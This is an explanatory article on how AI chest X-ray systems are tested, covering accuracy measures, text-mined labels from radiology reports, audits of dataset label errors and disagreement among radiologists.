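# How reliable is AI chest X-ray interpretation? Test labels, label errors and agreement with radiologists

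## How chest X-rays are read and what AI systems do with them

A chest X-ray, also called a chest radiograph or chest film, is a flat image of the lungs, heart, ribs and surrounding tissue. A machine sends a small dose of X-rays through the chest, and a detector on the far side records how much passes through. The examination is quick and cheap, and doctors around the world use it as their first look at the chest. Chest X-rays make up 30–40% of all X-ray examinations, according to *Chest radiographs and machine learning* (Jones, Buchlak and colleagues, 2021). About 70 million are taken in the US each year, according to Imaging Technology News (2026).

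A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, usually reads these X-rays. According to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, the UK has a 30% shortfall of radiologists and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report.

Researchers and companies have built AI systems to do part of this work. A developer trains a neural network on many old X-rays, each with a label saying what it shows, until the network can predict the labels of X-rays it wasn't trained on. To test the system, the tester runs it on more X-rays and compares its output with their labels. Most labels come from radiologists, who either wrote them into reports during ordinary work or provided them later for the test. A good result therefore mainly shows that the system agrees with radiologists, who also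 make mistakes. Whether it also shows that patients would be safer is harder to determine and depends heavily on the test's design.

### What a chest X-ray shows, and why it is hard to read

Dense material stops more X-rays and looks whiter. Bone is nearly white, air-filled lung is nearly black, and muscle, blood and other fluids are grey. A reader looks for pale patches where the lung should be dark, black areas without the fine markings of lung, and edges that have shifted or disappeared. Anything a reader reports seeing on the film is called a finding. Common findings include a nodule (a small round spot in the lung), a pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall), a pneumothorax (air in that same space, which lets the lung collapse) and consolidation (a patch of lung where fluid or other material has replaced the air).

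The first difficulty in reading a chest X-ray is that structures overlap. The image shows a three-dimensional chest in two dimensions, so each point combines everything the ray passed through. Ribs and the mediastinum, the tissue between the lungs that includes the heart and great vessels, obscure up to 40% of the lung, according to Jones and colleagues. A nodule behind the heart may differ only slightly in shade from its surroundings. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* lists nodules, pneumonia and pneumothorax among the findings that readers often miss.

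Some disease does not show on a chest X-ray. On the standard frontal view, roughly 200 millilitres of fluid must collect before it visibly blunts the sharp angle at the base of the lung, while about 75 is enough to show on a side view. The sickest patients also tend to get the worst images, because those who cannot stand are X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. A shallow breath, a crooked posture or tangled monitoring leads degrade the image further.

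Several diseases can also produce the same sign. *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier, 2024) is the latest edition of a standard vocabulary published by a society of chest imaging specialists. It defines consolidation as an appearance and adds that the word does not indicate the underlying condition. Pus from pneumonia, blood, and fluid from a failing heart can all cause consolidation by filling the air spaces. A form of collapsed lung called rounded atelectasis can also mislead, because it appears as a round mass against the lining of the lung, much as a tumour might.

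A chest X-ray often gives strong evidence for a finding but only weak evidence for a diagnosis. An AI system can be right that there is consolidation and wrong that there is pneumonia, so whether its answer is marked correct depends on which of the two is used as the test label.

Getting from a finding to a diagnosis usually takes information from outside the image. A pale patch suggests infection in a patient with three days of fever, but the same patch could be cancer in a heavy smoker who is losing weight. This context matters even when the X-ray looks normal. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may still need a CT scan after a normal chest X-ray. A CT scan is a set of cross-sectional X-ray images, which avoids most of the overlap between structures.

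### What a radiologist's report contains

After reading a chest X-ray, the radiologist writes a report to the doctor who requested it. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, suggests that the report start with the patient's details and the relevant clinical information. The body then describes the findings, names anything that limited the examination, answers the referring doctor's question and compares the film with earlier ones. The report ends with an "impression", which gives a specific diagnosis where possible, a list of candidate diagnoses where appropriate, and any further tests the radiologist suggests.

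An invented report for a 70-year-old with fever and a cough might read: "Consolidation at the base of the right lung, new since March. Small right pleural effusion. Heart size normal. Impression: probable pneumonia. Repeat the X-ray in six weeks to confirm it has cleared." Two of these statements depend on information that is not in the image. "New since March" requires the earlier X-ray, and "probable pneumonia" relies partly on the patient's fever.

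The example mentions a normal heart but leaves out the ribs, the spine and other structures, which is ordinary practice. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* compared six sets of guidelines from different countries and found that only three recommended reporting normal findings. If a report doesn't mention a pneumothorax, the radiologist may have looked and seen none, missed one, or decided that a tiny, already known one wasn't worth repeating.

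Hospitals also distinguish preliminary reports, which are used for immediate decisions, from final reports, which are the definitive record. The American College of Radiology warns that a preliminary report will very likely be limited or incomplete.

### What AI systems put out

Rather than a full report, most systems output a score, typically between 0 and 1, for each finding on a fixed list. The list may contain one finding or more than a hundred, and the system has no output for anything that is not on it. A higher score means that the X-ray looks more like the positive examples in the training data. The score is not necessarily a probability, so 0.8 for pneumothorax may not mean an 80% chance of one.

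Many systems also mark a region of the X-ray. Imaging Technology News reported that Qure.ai's qXR-Detect draws boxes around suspicious areas. Other products overlay a heatmap, with warm colours on the pixels that most influenced the score. Jones and colleagues caution that heatmaps are often hard to interpret and may mislead, even though they look like explanations.

A third kind of output classifies the whole film as normal or abnormal, but there is no agreed definition of "normal". One developer will count an old healed fracture, or the expected changes after an operation, as normal, while another will count it as abnormal. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to define the boundaries before hospitals rely on these classifications, and they want manufacturers to disclose the criteria they used.

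The newest systems are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, so they can draft a report in the usual form. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes one such model, Cognita CXR. A draft can contain errors that a score cannot, such as placing a real finding on the wrong side of the chest or comparing the film with an earlier one that does not exist.

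### Four uses, from most human checking to least

The same software error can be trivial or dangerous depending on what a human still does afterwards.

As a second reader, the software marks suspected findings on X-rays that a clinician reads anyway. If it misses a nodule, the clinician may still see it. However, false alarms take up time and can lead to needless scans, and the clinician may start to rely on the marks. One current product is DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which detects and locates suspected abnormalities. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

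Worklist prioritisation software changes the order in which radiologists read films by scanning new ones for urgent findings and moving suspicious ones up the queue. Qure.ai's qXR has FDA clearance to do this for pneumothorax and pleural effusion, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Qure.ai's AI chest x-ray software*. A radiologist still reads every film, so an error causes a delay, which can be serious. Jones and colleagues point out that software which promotes one finding pushes other emergencies down the queue, such as free gas under the diaphragm, a sign of a burst bowel. Their affiliations include Harrison.ai, which sells software covering many findings at once, so they have an interest in the argument, but moving some films up a queue does necessarily move others down.

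With report drafting, the software writes a report and the radiologist edits and approves it. The radiologist is supposed to check everything, but a fluent draft makes it easy to look less closely at the image itself, which weakens the check. Harrison.ai has a drafting system that uses the current film, earlier images and reports, and the patient's history. In late November 2026 it was investigational. The FDA had granted it a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review, but had not cleared it for sale. According to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), only 16% of devices with that designation have ever received marketing authorisation. Aidoc received the same designation in June for a feature that would draft preliminary reports on more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that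 reads chest X-rays*.

In the last use, AI reports some films without a radiologist. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian firm Oxipit, looks for films with no abnormal findings, then reports them and signs them off. It sends the rest to the worklist in order of priority, with overlays and labels for up to 75 findings, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. The product has carried a European CE mark (class IIb) since 2022, and the Swedish company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. UK law still forbids this use because a human must sign every report. The risk is that if ChestLink clears a film showing an early cancer, no one is due to check it. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared films, since the usual audits of disagreements between readers don't work when there is only one reader.

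### The basic measures of accuracy

All four uses need measures of how often the software is right. In an invented example, a hospital runs a system on 1,000 emergency patients to look for pleural effusion. The system scores each film, and the hospital counts any score at or above 0.5, the operating threshold, as positive. Testers then compare these results with the reference standard, which is the answer they treat as correct for each patient.

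| | Effusion present | No effusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System positive | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| System negative | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have an effusion. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the finding, here 20%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the finding whom the system correctly calls positive. If it detects 180 of the 200, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the finding whom the system correctly calls negative. If it calls 720 of the other 800 negative, its specificity is also 90%.

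A doctor looking at a patient's result needs to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here 180 of 260, or 69%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, here 720 of 740, or 97%.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold as much as on the system. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.3, and the system now catches 190 of the 200 effusions but also raises 200 false alarms among the other 800. Sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity drops to 75%, with ten fewer misses and 120 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if the system clears normal films on its own, since nobody will catch its misses. But if it works as a second reader and interrupts radiologists with 200 false alarms, they will soon switch it off.

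The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. Pairing each of the 200 patients who have an effusion with each of the 800 who do not gives 160,000 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the effusion has the higher score, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.95 means the system ranks 152,000 pairs correctly. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5. Developers like the AUC because it does not depend on prevalence or the choice of threshold. For the same reason, a hospital cannot use it to work out how many effusions the system will miss at the hospital's own threshold.

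It also doesn't show what happens when the system is used on a different group of patients. For example, a clinic that does routine check-ups, where 2% of patients have an effusion, might use the same system with the threshold back at 0.5.

| | Effusion present | No effusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System positive | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| System negative | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

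Sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, but the positive predictive value has fallen from 69% to 16%: of 116 alarms, 98 are false. The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

As prevalence falls, the second term in the denominator, the false alarms, becomes much larger than the first. The negative predictive value has risen to 99.8%, but a program that called every film normal would score 98% in this clinic.

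The example also assumes that the system is as sensitive at check-ups as in an emergency department, which is optimistic. Effusions in an emergency department are often large. Those found at a check-up are more likely to be small, so the system may well miss more of them.

### The steps of an evaluation

Any test of a chest X-ray system goes through four steps, and each leaves a question for whoever reads the result.

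1. Choose the cases. Do they resemble the patients the system will meet, in how common and how obvious the findings are, and in the hospitals and machines the films come from?
2. Set the labels. Who or what decided that a finding was present (a program that searched the old reports, radiologists who looked at the images again, a later CT scan), and how often was that decision wrong?
3. Compute a score. Does it measure correctness, or only agreement between two readers who may share the same mistake, as Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) does? And did the test include enough patients for a rare but dangerous miss to turn up?
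4. Infer something about care. Would the errors have changed anyone's treatment, and what do clinicians do differently once the system's answer is on the screen in front of them?

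## Test labels extracted from radiology reports

Testing a system on thousands of X-rays requires a label for each one, and having radiologists reread every film is expensive. Hospitals already have a report for almost every film, so many developers use software to extract labels from the reports and treat them as the correct answers. Errors in these report-derived labels can arise when the radiologist interprets the film and writes the report, or when the software converts the report into a label.

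### The public datasets

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays with labels for 14 findings. Software had extracted the labels from radiology reports. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), the NIH did not publish the reports, so the labels were hard for outsiders to check.

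Later that year a Stanford group trained a network called CheXNet on ChestX-ray14 and announced that it detected pneumonia at least as well as radiologists. The group made that comparison on films that radiologists had labelled, but it had trained the network on labels extracted from reports. The radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner then reviewed samples of the images and concluded that many labels did not match what the films showed. Her criticism applied most to the scores for other findings, because developers computed those against the same text-mined labels.

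Two larger datasets followed. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released *CheXpert*, a set of 224,316 films from 65,240 Stanford patients, along with the program that labelled them, the CheXpert labeller. MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 films from a Boston hospital, with public labels from the same program and reports that researchers can access. Much current research still trains and tests on these datasets, so mistakes in this one program can affect many published results.

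### From sentence to label

The CheXpert labeller first searches the report's impression for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled to cover the different ways of referring to each finding.

Next, the labeller classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It parses the grammar of the sentence and applies its rules in a fixed order. Some uncertainty rules come before the negation rules because a negation rule would otherwise match "exclude" in a phrase such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax" and mark the pneumothorax as absent. The other uncertainty rules come after the negation rules. A mention that matches no rule is labelled positive, so a negation that the rules miss becomes a false positive.

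Then it combines the mentions into one label per finding. A finding is labeled positive if it has at least one positive mention, uncertain if it has no positive mentions but at least one uncertain one, and negative if all its mentions are negative. A finding with no mentions is left blank. The list has 14 entries: 12 abnormalities, support devices such as tubes, and "No Finding".

Irvin and colleagues show the labeller's output for a real report. The radiologist described a net-like pattern that could mean "atypical infection or chronic fibrotic change", ruled out consolidation, effusion and pneumothorax, and noted some old rib fractures and mild wear in the lower spine. The labeller marked lung opacity (any abnormal pale area) and fracture as positive, pneumonia as uncertain, and the three excluded findings as negative. It left cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and several other findings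 blank. It did not record the spinal wear because its list has no entry for it.

Most accuracy measures need a yes or a no, so testers have to decide how to handle blank and uncertain labels. They usually count blanks as negative. They may discard uncertain labels, count them as positive or count them as negative, and the choice can make a large difference. In the CheXpert training data, 4,576 studies have a positive pneumonia label and 15,658 have an uncertain one, so counting uncertain labels as positive would more than quadruple the number of pneumonia cases.

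### Rules, neural networks and language models

The methods differ on the phrase "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", an example from *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020). The CheXpert labeller marks the fracture as positive because the wording matches none of its negation rules.

A neural labeller learns from examples instead. Smit and colleagues first trained BERT, a small language network, only on labels from the rule-based CheXpert labeller. Even this early version correctly marks the fracture as negative and handles misspellings such as "cariomegaly". For the final version, CheXbert, they used a BERT variant already trained on biomedical text, and added training on reports that radiologists had labelled by hand.

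To label reports with a general language model, a developer only has to write instructions. In the prompt from *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), 1 means a finding is present, −1 means it is uncertain and 0 means it is absent or not mentioned. A model that follows this prompt should correctly return 0 for the fracture, but it should also return 0 for pleural effusion, even though the phrase gives no information about it. The CheXpert labeller and CheXbert have a separate blank category for such findings. A DeepSeek-based tool in *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) has no uncertain category either, so it labels findings only as present or absent.

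Language models make it practical to label reports for longer lists of abnormalities. For *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), researchers used a language model to label reports for 76 kinds of abnormality instead of the usual 13, then trained a smaller BERT labeller on those labels.

Researchers usually score labellers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. They compare the labels with a person's reading of the report, so a perfect score would show only that the labels matched the text. On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, CheXbert averaged 0.798 and the CheXpert labeller 0.743. A radiologist scored 0.805 against a second radiologist reading the same reports, so CheXbert came close to the level of agreement between two experts on what the reports said.

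*ChestPheNoT* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared all three kinds of labeller but averaged the results differently. The paper's own system is a small language model trained mainly on CheXbert's labels, and it also quotes the sentence that supports each answer.

| Labeller | Method | Findings present, MIMIC-CXR | Findings present, NIH | Present, absent or uncertain, MIMIC-CXR | Present, absent or uncertain, NIH |
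|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Rules | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.782 | 0.495 |
| CheXbert | Neural network | 0.881 | 0.826 | 0.948 | 0.569 |
| ChestPheNoT | Language model trained for the task | 0.842 | 0.846 | 0.898 | 0.587 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General language model with one worked example | 0.724 | 0.711 | 0.650 | 0.476 |

All four get much worse at separating present, absent and uncertain findings on the NIH reports, partly because the list of findings is slightly different and partly because the reports are unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues give a breakdown for three systems, and all three did worst on uncertain mentions. The general models in their comparison date from 2024, so the table doesn't show how well the best current ones would do.

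People also interpret the same report differently. Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2023), in *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, had six people with different training label 200 Danish reports and compared their labels with a consensus of senior radiologists. On a correlation scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, a doctor with six years of radiology experience scored 0.77, a medical student 0.71, and a radiographer with 15 years' experience of taking X-rays 0.57.

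### Where the labels go wrong

Some errors are clear misreadings of the report. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report that concludes "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", which the CheXpert labeller marked positive for pneumonia. The "no" grammatically modifies "consolidation", so the labeller probably found no negation for "pneumonia" and applied its default label, positive.

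Better software can fix that kind of error, but it can't recover what the radiologist never wrote down. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 Stanford studies, one from radiologists who saw only the images and one from a radiologist who saw only the report impressions. In 101 studies, the image readers saw an enlarged heart but the report label was negative. One of these was an intensive care film, and a radiologist who reviewed the case explained that the reporting doctor had not mentioned the heart because its size was not relevant to that patient's care. In another case, the reporting doctor mentioned the heart in the findings section but not in the impression, the only part used for labelling.

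The opposite error often comes from earlier films. A radiologist who knows that a patient had fluid in the lungs yesterday may write "decreased pulmonary edema" today, and the label will be positive. Someone who sees only today's film may find too little fluid to report. Jain and colleagues counted 49 studies with oedema in the report label but not in the image label, and 65 with the same mismatch for pleural effusion. They think the earlier films explain part of both numbers. Radiologists also differ in how much fluid they require before reporting an effusion.

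Overlapping categories also cause disagreements. Oedema is one kind of lung opacity, and the radiologist who labelled the Stanford reports was told to mark only the most specific term and leave the broader one blank. The image readers marked every category separately. Once blanks were treated as negatives, a report of oedema counted as a report of no lung opacity. Jain and colleagues found the largest mismatch, in 223 of 500 studies, for enlarged cardiomediastinum, a broad category that includes an enlarged heart. They suspect the labelling instructions caused it.

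Report labels do not consistently match reviews of the images, even on whether a film is abnormal at all. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) describes a review of 1,000 studies in which 194 had an abnormal report label although the reviewers found nothing abnormal on the image.

Some of these mismatches are regular enough for software to learn. Jain and colleagues trained a labeller to predict from the report what a reader of the image would mark. Measured against the image readers' labels, its average F1 was 0.12 to 0.21 higher than that of a radiologist who faithfully labelled the same reports. But the labeller was trained on the output of an image-reading AI and may have learned that system's mistakes, so its labels are a doubtful standard for testing similar systems.

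### The 2025 audit

Rafferty and Rajan also asked two board-certified radiologists to check the public labels on 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 from each dataset for each of six labels. The radiologists marked each label "agree" or "disagree". Their overall agreement with the labels ranged from 49% to 59%, depending on the radiologist and the dataset.

Agreement varied widely by label. The radiologists accepted 75–85% of the "no finding" labels but only 15–45% of the pneumonia labels and 20–40% of the pneumothorax labels. The researchers then read the reports for the disputed images. In CheXpert, 64 of the 70 reports supported the radiologists and 5 supported the label. In MIMIC-CXR, 61 supported the radiologists and 8 supported the label, although the paper's breakdown adds up to 74 images instead of 71. The labeller therefore seems to have misread a reasonable report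 in most of the disputed cases.

That is hard to reconcile with the labeller's good scores elsewhere. When Irvin and colleagues tested it on Stanford reports, it detected negated pneumothorax with an F1 of 0.977. One possible explanation is that radiologists often mention a pneumothorax only to rule it out. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), radiologists labelled 735 MIMIC-CXR reports by hand. Based on the findings sections, they marked pneumothorax as ruled out in 335 reports and present in 23. If a labeller misread 5% of those negations as positive, it would add about 17 false positives to the 23 true ones, and over 40% of its positive labels would be wrong.

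The audit does not give an error rate for the datasets as a whole because it sampled the six labels equally, although "no finding" is far more common than pneumothorax in the images it drew from. With only 20 images per label, the lowest pneumothorax figure, 4 out of 20, is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 42%. The labels probably also look worse than they are because the researchers renamed the datasets' "lung lesion" label "lung cancer", although it covers much besides cancer.

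The radiologists also judged each case from a single frontal view, while many of the original reports used a side view too, which shows smaller effusions, so some of the labels they rejected may have been correct. The radiologists disagreed with each other on about one image in five. The audit is good evidence that positive labels for some findings are often wrong, but it doesn't measure the error rate precisely.

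### Labelling images and reports separately

Fytas and colleagues designed their study to separate disagreement about images from errors in labelling software. They took 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals, each with a frontal film and its report. Two consultant radiologists labelled the films without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants labelled the reports without seeing the films. Because no software extracted the labels, any mismatch between the two sets of labels had to come from the films, the reports or the people reading them.

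Labels from the reports often differed from labels from the images. Across 12 abnormalities, the image readers made 794 positive labels, of which 469 (59%) were negative in the reports. Of the 618 positive report labels, 245 (40%) were negative on the images. Findings that a report did not mention counted as negative.

The researchers measured agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They focused on the four findings with at least 50 positive cases.

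| Finding | Two readers of the images | Two readers of the reports | Images against reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23–0.25 |
| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.22–0.24 |
| Lung opacity | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54–0.56 |

The high agreement on reports is limited evidence that the labels are correct, because both people were reading the same sentences, written by one radiologist. If that radiologist misread the film, both could agree perfectly on the wrong answer. The agreement figures for images come from two independent readings of the film, which is a harder task.

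Labels for atelectasis can depend heavily on what reports leave unmentioned and on individual readers. Of 165 films with a positive image label, 123 (75%) had no positive report label. One of the report readers found only two reports in the set that explicitly ruled out atelectasis, so nearly all of the 123 reports must not have mentioned it. The two image readers also differed widely, with one marking atelectasis on 44 films and the other on 165. After the senior radiologist settled their disagreements, the totals were identical to the second reader's, so the reference standard for atelectasis looks like one person's threshold. The reports had 58 to 68 positives, so they would hardly seem to under-report atelectasis if the first reader's 44 films were the standard.

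In the MIMIC-CXR part of the study, which used 735 films, the radiologists labelled the findings section and the impression of each report separately. Average kappa between the two sections was only 0.34 across the four main findings, with 0.20 for atelectasis and 0.33 for pleural effusion. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what radiologists leave out when they summarise. An effusion was explicitly ruled out in 243 findings sections but only 37 impressions. Developers can therefore get quite different test labels from the same reports, depending on which section they use.

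Changing the labels also changed which AI system looked best. Fytas and colleagues ranked a range of image classifiers and vision-language models by AUC on each set of labels and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Across all the systems, the correlation was 0.96 for pleural effusion and 0.80 to 0.87 for atelectasis. Among just the vision-language models that the researchers had trained further on Cambridge data, the correlation for atelectasis was only about 0.2, with an uncertainty of about 0.2 either way. The top model for atelectasis on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels, and the top model for consolidation on the image labels ranked thirteenth on the report labels.

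These models had similar AUCs, so small changes could reorder them and produce the near-zero correlation without a good system turning into a bad one. When the researchers averaged over the four findings, the same model ranked first with either set of labels. Still, a hospital choosing a system to detect atelectasis should not put much weight on a narrow lead in a published ranking.

### Clinical context as a defence of report labels

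Fytas and colleagues reject the view that the image labels are the truth and the report labels a poor copy. The radiologist who wrote the report usually knew why the patient had come in and could often look at earlier films, while the image readers had only one film. The senior radiologist who reviewed the Cambridge disagreements traced many of them to this missing context. In the clearest case, consolidation, the reporting doctor could use the patient's history to decide what a pale patch was, while the image readers often settled for the vaguer "lung opacity". If the report was right, a test based on the image labels would wrongly penalize a system for agreeing with the report.

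Jain and colleagues also point out that a patient's history can bias a radiologist towards reporting something that is barely visible, or not visible at all. Even with that history, a doctor may sensibly leave a minor atelectasis out of a report because it would not change the patient's treatment. If the tester treats the missing mention as a negative, a system that correctly marks the atelectasis is given a false positive.

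The better standard depends on what the system is for. Image labels are the closer match for a second reader meant to point out everything visible, provided they reflect more than one person's threshold for marking a finding. Report labels suit a system that drafts reports, particularly if it also receives the patient's history and earlier films. A system that gets a single film cannot determine that an effusion has "decreased", so testing it on that word mostly measures the effect of withholding the earlier films.

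A more serious weakness for patient safety is that mistakes the system shares with the reporting radiologist go undetected when it is tested against report labels. One of the Stanford reports that Jain and colleagues reviewed left out a pleural effusion, an omission that the reviewing radiologist judged to be an error. A system that missed the same effusion would have been scored as correct.

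## Test labels set by radiologists who read the images

Testers can get labels that do not depend on the original report by asking radiologists to read the films again. Radiologists often disagree about the same film, so testers commonly ask several and then need a rule for combining their answers into one label.

### Turning several readings into one label

The cheapest option is to have one radiologist label the images. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested software for adult X-rays on children's X-rays, using reference labels set by a single chest radiologist who also consulted any available CT scans, laboratory results and patient histories. The extra information probably improved the labels, but with only one reader, we can't tell which labels another radiologist would dispute. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*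 that relying on a single answer leaves the uncertainty in a label unmeasured rather than removing it.

A majority vote needs at least three readers. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, which tested a system called CheXNeXt, used the majority answer from three chest specialists who independently labelled the same 420 films.

Using a third reader only to break ties saves some of that work. In *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs*, a tuberculosis study in India, two radiologists read every case and a third read only the cases on which they disagreed. If the third reader doesn't know the earlier answers, this gives the same label as a majority vote of all three. If the third reader is a senior colleague who sees both answers and decides between them, the label can depend on that one person's threshold, as seems to have happened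 with atelectasis in the Cambridge study. Elangovan and colleagues would count such a decision as one more opinion, since another adjudicator might decide differently.

In a panel discussion, the readers see each other's answers and comments, look at the film again and try to agree.

These methods can give different labels for the same film. Suppose five radiologists read a film that may show a small pneumothorax at the top of the left lung. Readers A and D mark it present, while B, C and E mark it absent.

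| Method | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Single reader | A reads alone | Positive |
| Single reader | B reads alone | Negative |
| Majority vote | All five vote, 2 to 3 | Negative |
| Tie-breaker | A and B disagree, D decides | Positive |
| Tie-breaker | A and B disagree, C decides | Negative |
| Panel discussion | D points to a thin line with no lung markings beyond it, and the others agree | Positive |
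| Panel discussion | B argues that the line is a fold of skin, and the others agree | Negative |

A majority vote of three radiologists would depend on which three were asked. Of the ten possible panels, the three that include both A and D would call the film positive, and the other seven would call it negative. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* warns that single readers and majority votes may both miss difficult but critical findings.

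Averaging radiologists' grades can produce a test label that none of them chose. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, three radiologists graded the urgency of each film from 1 (normal) to 5 (critical), and the researchers averaged the grades when there was no majority. Grades of 1, 4 and 5 would average 3.3, which is closest to 3 ("clinically relevant").

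### Estimating each reader's error rates

A majority vote gives careful and careless readers equal weight. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates the readers' error rates and the labels together. It usually starts with the majority votes as provisional labels. It compares each reader's answers with those labels to estimate the reader's sensitivity and specificity, then uses these estimates to recalculate how likely each film is to be positive. It repeats both steps, replacing the old labels with the new probabilities each time, until the estimates barely change.

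For each film, the calculation starts from the odds that a film in the set has the finding, which are prevalence / (1 − prevalence). Each reader's answer then multiplies the odds:

- a "yes" by sensitivity / (1 − specificity)
- a "no" by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Suppose 10% of the films show a pneumothorax. Readers A and D have a sensitivity of 90%, the other three have 50%, and all five have a specificity of 95%. The odds that the disputed film shows a pneumothorax are then 1/9 × 18 × 18 × 0.526 × 0.526 × 0.526, or about 5.2 to 1. This is a probability of 84%, even though three of the five readers said no. If all five had a sensitivity of 70%, the same votes would give a probability of 41%.

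The method assumes that readers make their mistakes independently, but they tend to miss the same faint nodules. If most of them miss a nodule, the method may treat the few who saw it as prone to false alarms.

Estimating how often each radiologist misses an abnormality also requires enough abnormal films read by that radiologist. VinDr-CXR is a public dataset labelled by 17 radiologists, three of whom read each training film. According to *Learning from Multiple Expert Annotators for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* (2022), the same three radiologists read 3,315 of the 3,516 abnormal training films. That leaves 201 abnormal films for estimating how often the other 14 miss something.

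### How far radiologists disagree

The CheXpert test set has 668 images from 500 Stanford studies, each from a different patient. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021) describes how eight radiologists judged whether each of the 14 entries on the CheXpert list was present, probably present, probably absent or absent. The researchers counted the first two answers as positive and the last two as negative, and used the majority vote of five radiologists as the reference standard. The resulting labels therefore don't record how certain those five were. Irvin and colleagues compared the other three radiologists with their AI system.

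Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, examined how much the labels depended on the choice of five readers. There are 56 ways to choose five readers from eight. If the eight split 6 to 2, every panel of five gives the same label. If they split 5 to 3, ten of the 56 panels reverse the majority's label, and if they split 4 to 4, half the panels call the film positive.

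A catalogue entry for the readings, *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019), lists agreement above 90% for pneumothorax and support devices but low agreement for pneumonia and consolidation. A different group of radiologists could therefore have changed many of the pneumonia and consolidation labels. Low agreement on pneumonia is unsurprising because it is a clinical diagnosis, as Irvin and colleagues acknowledged when they included it as a label.

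Three datasets from 2026 show how agreement between readers varies by finding. The largest, *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), contains recordings of 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries talking through Stanford films. At least two people read 22,712 of the films, and most of these had exactly two readers, since there were 47,297 readings in total. Agreement, measured with a form of kappa that allows for more than two readers, ranged from 0.92 for pneumothorax to 0.23 for "pleural other", a category that covers thickening and scarring of the lining of the lung.

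The readings weren't fully independent. Readers could see the original report after about two minutes, and the median reading took 5.3 minutes, so two readers may have agreed because they had read the same report. They can't have just copied the reports, because they named only 55% of the pneumothoraces and 37% of the pneumonias listed in them. Sharma and colleagues also give a disagreement rate of 37.6% for pneumothorax on 300 held-out films, the highest among the nine categories they list. That is hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.92, unless the two calculations count films very differently.

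The second dataset, REVEAL-CXR, is a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) benchmark of 200 studies for testing language models that read images. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 specialist chest radiologists reviewed 1,000 candidate studies, with three radiologists for each. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.74 and 0.81 for eight findings, 0.71 for lung nodules, 0.65 for aneurysms, 0.63 for enlarged lymph nodes and only 0.48 for airspace opacity, a pale area where something has filled the air spaces.

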